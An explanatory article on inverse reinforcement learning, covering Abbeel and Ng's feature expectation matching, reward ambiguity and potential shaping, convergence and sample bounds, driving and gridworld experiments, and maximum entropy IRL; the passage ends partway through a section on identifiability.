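# Abbeel and Ng's feature expectation matching and the problem of reward ambiguity

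## Why behaviour does not determine a reward

Feature expectation matching, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), lets a machine learn a task from an expert's demonstrations. The learner observes an expert, such as a human driver, and adds up measurable features of the expert's behaviour, like time spent in the right lane or the number of collisions. It then searches for a way of acting that produces the same totals. If the expert's goal is a weighted sum of those features, a learner that matches the totals does about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, without having to find the weights.

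A reward function expresses numerically what an agent is trying to achieve. The method matters because many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour, a problem called reward ambiguity. A learner therefore cannot, in general, take the obvious approach of working out an expert's reward and then pursuing it. Even unlimited observation of a flawless expert leaves many possible rewards, and the inference is harder still if the expert makes mistakes that follow no known pattern.

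### Driving as a Markov decision process

The usual model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a sequence of choices made under uncertainty. Abbeel and Ng's main example is highway driving. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. Actions are what the driver can do, and Abbeel and Ng's simulator had five: steer to one of three lanes, or drive off the road on the left or on the right. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. The reward function R gives each state a score, say a small positive number for the right lane and a large negative one for a collision.

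A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. With γ = 0.9, one point per step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)], where sₜ is the state at step t. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. In the simulator, the car moved at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Whether an optimal policy leaves the road in these cases depends on how the reward for driving off the road compares with the reward for hitting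 a car.

Standard algorithms can compute an optimal policy once the reward and the transition probabilities are specified, but specifying the reward is hard. Drivers try to keep a safe following distance, stay clear of the curb and pedestrians, maintain a reasonable speed and avoid changing lanes too often, and they may slightly prefer the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could not confidently supply the weights even though they drove competently. They added that the true reward may be easy to state in English, for instance as "personal happiness", but nobody can write happiness as a function of the positions of cars. In practice, engineers adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right.

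People teach a teenager to drive by demonstrating rather than by listing reward weights. Abbeel and Ng called learning from demonstrations apprenticeship learning, and most earlier work on it trained a program to copy the expert's action in each state. Atkeson and Schaal instead made a robot arm follow a demonstrated path and penalised it for straying. That approach would fail on a highway because the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng focused on the reward because researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to maximise reward, regard it as the most succinct and transferable definition of a task.

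### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. According to LessWrong's entry on IRL, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly as a route to apprenticeship learning and partly because the rewards of humans and animals cannot be observed directly. Economists have long studied a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and wants to infer the preferences behind their choices.

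Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short derivation. If the reward depends only on the current state, an action taken in state s is worth R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. R(s) is the same for every action, so it does not affect which action is best. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under its chosen action as under any other.

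In matrix form, label the chosen action in each state a₁, and let P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities for a₁ and for some other action a. The values of the states under the policy are V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, and the condition becomes

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Each line of this condition is a linear inequality in R with zero on the right, so R = 0 always satisfies it. If some reward satisfies it, so does any positive multiple of that reward, and if two rewards satisfy it, so does their sum. The solutions therefore form a cone, and more data about the same policy cannot shrink that cone to a point.

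Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing one reward from the set. The main one prefers a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest possible margin. As lecture notes from Brown University (2024) explain, this rule needs a cap on the size of the rewards, because otherwise scaling them up would widen the margin without limit. Ng and Russell also added an adjustable penalty which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. Linear programming, a standard and efficient optimisation method, can then find a reward. However, the result depends a good deal on the heuristics as well as the observed behaviour. For example, a driver's behaviour gives no evidence that the driver's reward is zero in most states.

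### Zero, rescaled and shaped rewards

The all-zero reward is the clearest example of ambiguity. If every state has zero reward, every policy has value zero and is therefore optimal, including the expert's. This reward is consistent with any behaviour, so it gives no basis for choosing one policy over another.

Rescaling the reward creates a milder ambiguity. Multiplying every reward by 5 makes every policy's value 5 times as large, so the best policy stays the best. We therefore cannot tell from an optimal driver's behaviour how strongly, in absolute terms, the driver cares about driving well.

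Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a next state s′, where Φ, called a potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this never changes which policies are optimal. They wanted to know which bonus rewards are safe to add, since designers often use them to speed up learning.

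Take a road with two lanes, A and B, and let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. The added amounts are:

- from A to B: 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9
- from B to A: 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10
- staying in B: 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1
- staying in A: 0

A car that starts in A, moves to B and stays there collects 9 at once and then −1 at every later step. The later steps are worth −0.9 − 0.81 − … = −9 in total, which cancels the 9. If it returns to A at the second step instead, it collects 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. The cancellation is general. Over a whole trajectory the added terms are

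[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

and each +γΦ(s₁), +γ²Φ(s₂) and so on meets its own negative in the next bracket. Only −Φ(s₀) survives, the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence.

Now suppose the driver's real reward is 1 for each step that begins in lane A and 0 for each step that begins in lane B.

| Start | Plan | Total, real reward | Total, shaped reward |
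|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay in A | 10 | 10 |
| A | Alternate between lanes | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| A | Move to B and stay | 1 | 1 |
| B | Move to A and stay | 9 | −1 |
| B | Alternate between lanes | 4.74 | −5.26 |
| B | Stay in B | 0 | −10 |

Shaping changes every total from A by −Φ(A) = 0 and every total from B by −Φ(B) = −10, so the ranking of plans is the same in both columns. But the shaped reward gives 10 for moving from A to B and −10 for moving back. Anyone who read those numbers as the driver's preferences would conclude that the driver strongly prefers lane B, when the driver actually prefers lane A.

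The penalty for going back is essential because without it, a flat bonus of 9 for each move from A to B would make alternating between lanes worth about 52.6 from A, more than staying there. Ng, Harada and Russell traced several well-known failures of hand-made bonuses to terms that did not come from a potential. They also proved a converse, restated in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), that potential shaping is the only additive change that preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping and rescaling together correspond exactly to multiplying the total reward of every trajectory by a positive constant and adding another constant.

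### How much ambiguity remains in one environment

An observer of a single expert usually sees only one environment, with one set of transition probabilities, which makes the ambiguity wider still. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out its exact extent in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For any choice of state values, every reward that makes the expert's actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short, by any amount, explains the behaviour equally well. For example, if a driver can reach any of three lanes in one step and always heads for the right lane and stays there, the right lane must be the best one. An observer can't tell whether the driver finds the left lane worse than the middle, because the optimal behaviour is the same either way.

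Demonstrations reveal less than a full policy does, because they cover only the states the expert visits. If the expert never leaves the road, the rewards for being off it can take almost any values, as long as they do not make leaving attractive.

Imperfect experts can reveal more. If a driver sometimes takes worse actions, and the probability of each action falls with how much worse it is according to a known formula, then we can learn how much worse each action is from how often the driver takes it. Skalse and colleagues proved that even this leaves potential shaping undetermined. It also leaves undetermined how the reward for an action is spread over its possible outcomes, if the average stays the same. The ambiguity from potential shaping is less surprising once we count the unknowns. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that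 with |S| states and |A| actions, a policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one. A reward for each state and action contains |S||A|. The policy therefore has one fewer free number per state than the reward, and a potential adds exactly one number per state.

This ambiguity need not matter if the learner will act in the same environment as the expert, since any reward with exactly the expert's optimal policies will then serve. It can matter a great deal in other environments, because rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour in another, as Rawat and Rust show. On the two-lane road, suppose the shaped reward assigns an amount to each action in each lane. Steering from A towards B then gives a reward of 10. On ice, where half of those attempts fail, the learner receives the 10 even when the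 car stays in A. The best policy under the shaped reward is now to keep steering towards B and to come straight back after each success, while the real reward still favours staying in A. The original form of shaping avoids this problem because it depends on the lane the car actually reaches, but an observer cannot tell from behaviour on the dry road which form of reward has been recovered.

### Features and feature expectations

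Abbeel and Ng narrowed the problem with an assumption about the form of the reward. A feature is a measurable property of a state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their simulator had fifteen: five recorded the car's lane, with the two off-road strips counted as lanes, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in that lane. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features,

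R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is a list of weights that only the expert's behaviour reflects. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. How restrictive this is depends on the features. With a separate feature for every state and action the form covers any reward whatever; with a handful, it excludes everything the designer forgot to measure.

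The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of each feature, μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)]. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the weights come outside the expectation, and the value of the policy is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every choice of weights.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the features are "in the right lane", "in the middle lane" and "in a collision". One policy always stays in the right lane and hits a slow car at step 2 (counting from 0), after which, for simplicity, it drives on. Its feature expectations are (10, 0, 0.81), since 0.9² = 0.81. Another policy swerves into the middle lane for that one step and then returns, so its feature expectations are (9.19, 0.81, 0). With weights (0.3, 0.1, −0.6), the first policy has value 3 − 0.486 = 2.514 and the second has value 2.757 + 0.081 =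 2.838, so swerving is better. With weights (0.6, 0.3, −0.1), which describe a driver who minds collisions very little, the values are 5.919 and 5.757, so the first policy is better.

The reward is still ambiguous when it is linear in the features. Setting all the weights to zero explains any behaviour, and halving them all does not change how policies rank. The driving features also allow a case of potential shaping. The car is always in exactly one of the five lanes, so adding the same small amount to all five lane weights adds a constant to the reward at every step without changing the ranking of policies.

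Feature expectations, unlike weights, can be estimated by watching the expert. For a two-minute demonstration of considerate driving, Abbeel and Ng reported about 0.60 for the right lane, 0.20 for the middle lane, 0.13 for the left lane, 0.07 for the strip off the road to the right, and zero for collisions, on a scale where the first four figures add up to one. Many different weights are consistent with those numbers. Abbeel and Ng asked whether a learner that has the numbers but cannot tell which weights are the expert's can still perform well under the expert's reward.

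## How matching works and what it guarantees

Such a learner can perform well, and the proof takes one line. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner has a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of μ_E, measured as ordinary straight-line distance. The value of a policy is w·μ(π), so the difference in value between learner and expert is

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

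where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which holds for any two lists of numbers. The second needs ‖w‖ ≤ 1. That follows from the assumption that the absolute weights add up to at most 1, because the length of a list never exceeds the sum of its absolute values.

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations to within ε performs within ε of the expert under every permitted w, including the true one. This holds even if the expert's weights are unknown and the expert isn't optimal, but it also means the learner can't do much better than the expert. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a recent textbook, still presents matching as the way to deal with reward ambiguity. Its version requires a close match from every starting state, whereas Abbeel and Ng averaged over starting states, so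 their learner can do worse than the expert from some states and better from others.

### Finding a matching policy

The remaining problem is to find such a policy. Abbeel and Ng's main algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy in the collection by the widest possible margin t.
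3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s), using any standard method.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2 resembles Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule for choosing a reward, but here the reward serves only to find the next policy. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the reward as a classifier that separates the expert from all the policies found so far, and step 4 as a search for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the expert. The comparison is exact because a support vector machine, a standard classification method, solves the same optimisation problem.

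If no weights make the expert outperform every collected policy by more than ε, some mixture of those policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. A mixture picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout, so its feature expectations are the average of the policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of picking each policy.

Suppose a driver chooses one of two lanes on entering a road and stays in it. The features are "in the right lane" and "in the left lane", scaled so that their totals add up to one. Always choosing right gives (1, 0), and always choosing left gives (0, 1). The expert chooses right on 60% of trips, which gives (0.6, 0.4).

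The algorithm starts with the policy of always choosing left. Subtracting this policy's features from the expert's gives (0.6, −0.6), and the weights that most favour the expert over this policy point in that direction. With w = (0.6, −0.6), always choosing right is worth 0.6 and always choosing left is worth −0.6, so the algorithm adds "always right" to its collection. Choosing right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4 now gives 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4), which matches the expert's features exactly.

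The guessed reward is nevertheless wrong. It strongly favors the right lane, so a driver who had it would always choose that lane. If the expert is optimal, then 0.6w₁ + 0.4w₂ must be at least as large as both w₁ and w₂. A weighted average of two numbers can equal the larger one only if the numbers are the same, so the expert must be indifferent between the lanes. The mixed policy still has exactly the expert's value under any weights.

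### The projection version and the final choice

Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version that avoids the optimisation in step 2. It keeps a single running point μ̄, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations, and uses w = μ_E − μ̄ as the next reward. If the best policy for that reward has feature expectations μ′, the running point moves along the line towards μ′ and stops where it is closest to the expert:

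μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ′ − μ̄), with α = (μ′ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ′ − μ̄‖².

In the two-lane example, α = (1, −1)·(0.6, −0.6) / 2 = 0.6, and the running point lands on the expert in one move.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that this algorithm is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method, a general optimisation method from 1956. It minimises a function over a region by repeatedly moving towards whichever corner looks best from the current point. Here the function is the squared distance to the expert, and the corners are the feature expectations of deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. A grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions has 4¹⁶³⁸⁴ deterministic policies, far too many to list. But finding the best corner in a given direction only requires solving an MDP with a known reward, which standard algorithms do efficiently.

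Once the algorithm stops, there are two ways to get a policy from the collection. One is for a person to look through the policies and pick one that behaves acceptably. For any weights, at least one policy in the collection is no more than ε worse than the expert, but which one depends on the weights. The algorithm doesn't determine the true weights, so the person has to judge which policy is acceptable. The person needs to inspect at most k + 1 policies, where k is the number of features, so at most 16 with the driving features.

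The other way is to mix the policies to get as close as possible to the expert, which needs no human judgement and gives the guarantee for all weights at once. To avoid the initial random draw, one can convert the mixture into an ordinary policy. In each state, the new policy takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the mixture's discounted visits to the state. Zahavy and colleagues cite a proof that this leaves the feature expectations unchanged. Other policies may have the same feature expectations (*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018), and the algorithm returns one of them.

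### How many rounds the algorithm needs

Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 states that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

The proof tracks the distance d between the running point and the expert's feature expectations. The new policy is optimal for the reward whose weights point from the running point towards the expert's feature expectations, so it scores at least as well as the expert under that reward. Its feature expectations therefore lie at least as far in that direction as the expert's, and the line from the running point to the new policy's feature expectations passes closer to the expert's than the running point is.

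How much closer each round gets depends on how far to one side the new policy lies. Every feature total is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two policies can be further apart than D = √k/(1 − γ). By a geometric argument, each round multiplies the distance d by at most D/√(D² + d²). While d is above ε, this factor is at most D/√(D² + ε²), and counting the rounds needed to shrink the distance from D to ε at that rate gives the theorem. The version with the widest margin does at least as well per round, because it can use the best mixture of all the policies it has collected.

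With 15 features and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, the bound is about 11,000 rounds. Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30 rounds. Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm, which lowers the bound to about 6,000. They also proposed a variant that takes weight away from poor policies added early. The rounds it needs grow only with log(1/ε), though at a rate that depends on the problem's geometry. It converged faster than the original in their gridworld and driving tests.

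### How many demonstrations the learner needs

So far the expert's feature expectations have been exact, but in practice the learner estimates them from m demonstrations. According to Theorem 2, the learner comes within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The proof allows an error of ε/2 in the estimate and another ε/2 for the distance between the learner and the estimate. After multiplying by 1 − γ, each feature total lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of m such totals differs from its expected value by more than τ to 2exp(−2τ²m). The chance that any of the k features is off by that much is at most k times as large. Choosing τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k) keeps the whole list of estimates within ε/2 of the true values, and setting 2k·exp(−2τ²m) equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

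With k = 15, ε(1 − γ) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3,000 × log 600, or about 19,200 demonstrations. These values allow an average loss of 0.1 per step, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1, and a 5% risk of failure. At two minutes each, the demonstrations would take about 640 hours of driving. Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute demonstration for each driving style.

Part of the gap arises because the proof gives a looser bound than necessary. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) proves a bound without the factor k for a related algorithm. After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believed that the same analysis covers the projection version. If so, 19,200 would fall to about 1,280. The theorem also counts a whole drive as one sample, although two minutes at ten steps per second can include many encounters with other cars.

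Bounds of this kind are weak when demonstrations are scarce. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that the usual worst-case bound for feature matching is no better than the largest possible loss until the number of demonstrations exceeds the number of state-action pairs. Yet matching methods have come close to expert performance on simulated locomotion tasks of 1,000 steps after one demonstration. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of tasks where a wrong action leads to a bad state with no way back, such as a fall. The learner can then match the later part of a demonstration only by acting correctly earlier, even in states the expert never visited. They prove this for a related method and also construct tasks where the worst case occurs. The explanation doesn't obviously apply to Abbeel and Ng's simulator,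 where the car drives on after a crash.

### The cost of wrong features

More demonstrations cannot compensate for a missing feature. Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) + r(s), where r(s) is the part that the features leave out and is never larger than e in absolute value. The learner's value minus the expert's is then

w·(μ(π) − μ_E) + E[Σ γᵗr(sₜ) | learner] − E[Σ γᵗr(sₜ) | expert].

Matching keeps the first term within ε. Each of the other two lies between −e/(1 − γ) and e/(1 − γ), since e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ). In the worst case the expert always collects +e and the learner always collects −e, so the learner can lose up to 2e/(1 − γ) on top of ε. Abbeel and Ng stated only that the loss is proportional to e, while Syed and Schapire included the factor 2/(1 − γ) in their theorem.

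The fifteen driving features have a gap of this kind because they leave out lane changes, which drivers try not to make too often. A learner could match the expert's share of time in each lane while weaving constantly. If each lane change reduces the reward by 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a learner that changes lanes at every step loses up to 0.1/0.01 = 10 in total discounted reward compared with a driver who rarely does, and none of the lane features reflects the difference.

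A separate feature for every state-action pair would remove this error but raise k to 65,536 on the 128 by 128 grid. With the same ε(1 − γ) and δ as before, the formula in Theorem 2 then gives about 194 million demonstrations, instead of about 100,000 for 64 features. The limit on the weights also becomes a problem. A reward of 1 for every pair has a weight vector of length √65,536 = 256, so its guarantee is 256ε rather than ε. And a learner that matches how often the expert takes each action in each state is just copying the expert in the states the expert visits. A short list of features needs less data because the designer has already decided what can matter, and that decision is a substantial assumption when the reward stands for human values.

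The scale of the features also matters. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) pointed out that a small mismatch in a feature causes a large loss if the feature's scale greatly understates how much the expert cares about it. They tested the widest-margin algorithm on 10 by 10 grids, measuring how far the learned action probabilities were from the expert's. Its average error was 0.047 with the original features, 0.070 after a linear transformation of them and 0.247 with random noise added. Their own method, which adjusts a reward until the resulting policy copies the expert's actions, had an error of 0.016 with the noisy features. The increase under noise is large enough to take seriously, although the figures varied widely between runs and the measure suits methods that aim to copy actions, which feature matching does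 not.

### The gridworld experiment

In their first experiment, Abbeel and Ng knew the true reward, so they could measure performance directly. They divided a 128 by 128 grid into 64 square regions and used one feature per region. Each region had a one in ten chance of having a positive reward of random size. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of actions failed and produced a random move. The expert followed the optimal policy.

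Abbeel and Ng compared feature matching with three forms of direct imitation. One copied the expert's action in any state that appeared in the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, either taking actions as often as the expert did there or always taking the expert's most common action. Feature matching approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than state-by-state copying needed. The regional methods beat state-by-state copying when demonstrations were few, but never reached the expert's level because one rule per region is too crude. When they specified which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were, feature matching needed even fewer demonstrations.

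The comparison favours feature matching in some respects. The algorithm was given the transition probabilities, which the imitation methods did not use, and its features could represent the true reward exactly. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the best policy in its collection, and identifying that policy requires the true reward or a person with good judgement.

More recent theory suggests that the advantage depends on the task. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) studied a related method with linear rewards and an expert who acts with some randomness. They found that when transitions are deterministic and each method's assumptions hold, IRL and direct imitation improve at the same rate as the number of demonstrations grows. IRL is preferable if a few reward features explain the expert but the policy is hard to write down, and direct imitation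 is preferable in the opposite case. The gridworld is an example of the first case, because IRL has to learn only 64 weights, while direct imitation has to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells.

### Five driving styles

For the driving experiment, one of the authors drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The "nice" style avoided collisions and favoured the right lane, and the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" left the road to avoid cars in the right lane, and "right lane nasty" drove off the road on the right and came back to hit them. The fifth style stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy for each style by inspection. The table gives their figures for the expert and then the learner.

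| Style | Collisions | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.133 / 0.090 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 |
| 2. Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.063 / 0.105 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| 3. Right lane nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 |
| 4. Right lane nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 |
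| 5. Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Most of the figures are close, but the nasty style is a poor match. The expert spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner only 32%, mostly because the learner spent more time in the right lane. One likely reason is that Abbeel and Ng selected a single policy rather than a mixture, and a single policy may be unable to reproduce the expert's averages, just as neither policy in the two-lane example could. The mismatch would matter to a driver who cared about the lane as well as hitting cars, but not to one who cared only about hitting cars, since the learner collided slightly more often than the expert.

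The weights behind the selected policies mostly make sense. For the nice style, they are negative for collisions and leaving the road, and highest for the right lane. But for "right lane nasty", the right lane has a slightly higher weight (0.059) than the strip beside it (0.056), even though the expert spent 71% of the time on the strip. Abbeel and Ng cautioned that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

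Nobody specified a true reward for any of the driving styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not calculate how much value the learner lost. Instead, they watched it drive and judged that it had reproduced each style. They published videos of the demonstrations and the learned driving.

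## Later ways to choose a policy: maximum entropy and worst-case games

Many policies can match an expert's feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this leaves the policy ambiguous as well as the reward. If the expert is not optimal, the learner needs a mixture of policies, and many mixtures fit equally well.

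Suppose a driver can take three routes to work, with one, two and three turns, and the only feature is the number of turns. The driver averages two turns per trip. A learner that always takes the two-turn route matches this average. So does one that tosses a fair coin between the one-turn and three-turn routes, or one that takes each route a third of the time. If the driver's reward is a fixed penalty per turn, all three learners earn the same average reward. But the probabilities they give to the two-turn route on tomorrow's trip are 1, 0 and 1/3.

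### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues chose a policy using Jaynes's (1957) principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly it spreads probability. Under this principle, one picks the most even distribution that fits the data, because any other would favour some outcomes without support from the data. In the example, always taking the two-turn route has entropy 0, the coin toss has log 2 ≈ 0.69, and taking each route a third of the time has log 3 ≈ 1.10, so maximum entropy selects the last.

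To solve the problem in general, attach a multiplier to each feature total that has to match, and set the derivative with respect to each path's probability to zero. The result is

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ),

where f(path) lists the feature totals along the path, θ lists the multipliers, and Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths, so that the probabilities add up to one. This form holds when transitions are deterministic. The multipliers act as reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

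The learner finds θ by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated paths. If f_E is the expert's average feature total, the average log-likelihood is θ·f_E − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature total under the model, so the gradient is

f_E − Σ P(path) f(path),

the expert's totals minus the learner's. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the totals match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

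If the driver instead averages 1.5 turns, the gradient at θ = 0 is −0.5, because the model averages 2 turns there, so θ has to fall. With x = e^θ, the routes have probabilities proportional to x, x² and x³, and the average number of turns is 1.5 when 3x² + x − 1 = 0. That gives x ≈ 0.434 and θ ≈ −0.83, with probabilities of about 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12. If the driver always took the one-turn route, no finite θ would fit exactly, because the likelihood would keep rising as θ fell.

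Real road networks have far too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the end of the trip to find how much the paths following each action contribute to Z(θ). It then works forwards to find the expected frequency of visits to each state under the model. Those frequencies are enough to compute the gradient.

Some earlier methods applied an exponential rule to single actions, based on the value of the best route still available after each one. Suppose a driver can take a direct road or a road that later splits in two, and all three routes are equally good. The action rule gives the direct road a probability of 50% and the other two routes 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each route a third. On the return trip the roads branch in different places, so the action rule's probabilities change even though the routes are the same.

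### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP with more than 300,000 road segments as states. The 22 features described road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

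| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action rule, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action rule, cheapest route under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

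The improvements were statistically significant, though maximum entropy led the best version of the action rule by only about one percentage point in distance and two in nearly correct trips. The gap in log probability is more impressive, because it means that maximum entropy gave a typical real route about 2.9 times as much probability. Abbeel and Ng's own algorithm was not in the comparison. The study also measured prediction, where the choice among matching policies matters most, rather than how well a learner would do by the drivers' own standards.

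### Random transitions

The method suits taxi routes because a driver's actions have predictable results. When actions have random results, the exact distribution over paths is generally intractable. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour, and approximated the distribution by multiplying exp(θ·f(path)) by the probability of the path's transitions.

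*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains how this approximation leads to reckless behaviour. Suppose a safe road is worth 3, and a shortcut is worth 5 if it works and −100 if it ends in a crash, with even odds. The safe road gets a weight of e³ ≈ 20.1, the successful shortcut gets 0.5 × e⁵ ≈ 74.2, and the crash gets almost nothing. The model therefore assigns a 79% probability to taking the shortcut and almost none to crashing. No real driver can achieve this, because half of all shortcuts end in a crash, which gives the shortcut a true expected value of −47.5. The model's feature totals may still match the expert's, but those of a car that follows the model's policy will not, so the guarantee is lost.

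Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey repaired this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy. The entropy of a whole path has two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the environment's randomness. Maximising both favours actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy counts only the first part, the uncertainty of each action given the current state. The solution resembles ordinary planning:

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],  V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),  π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

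Here Q is the value of an action, and V is a smoothed version of the best action's value. The expectation now averages over good and bad outcomes before the exponential is applied, so the shortcut has Q = −47.5, compared with 3 for the safe road, and its probability is practically zero. The learner alternates between solving these equations and adjusting θ by the difference in feature totals. With deterministic transitions, the method reduces to the 2008 version.

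Gleave and Toyer also mention a justification that doesn't depend on intuitions about evenness. If an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens.

### One policy, but still many rewards

Maximum entropy selects a single distribution over behaviour, but it does not in general identify the expert's reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described exactly what remains open when the expert maximises reward plus λ times causal entropy. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

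f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

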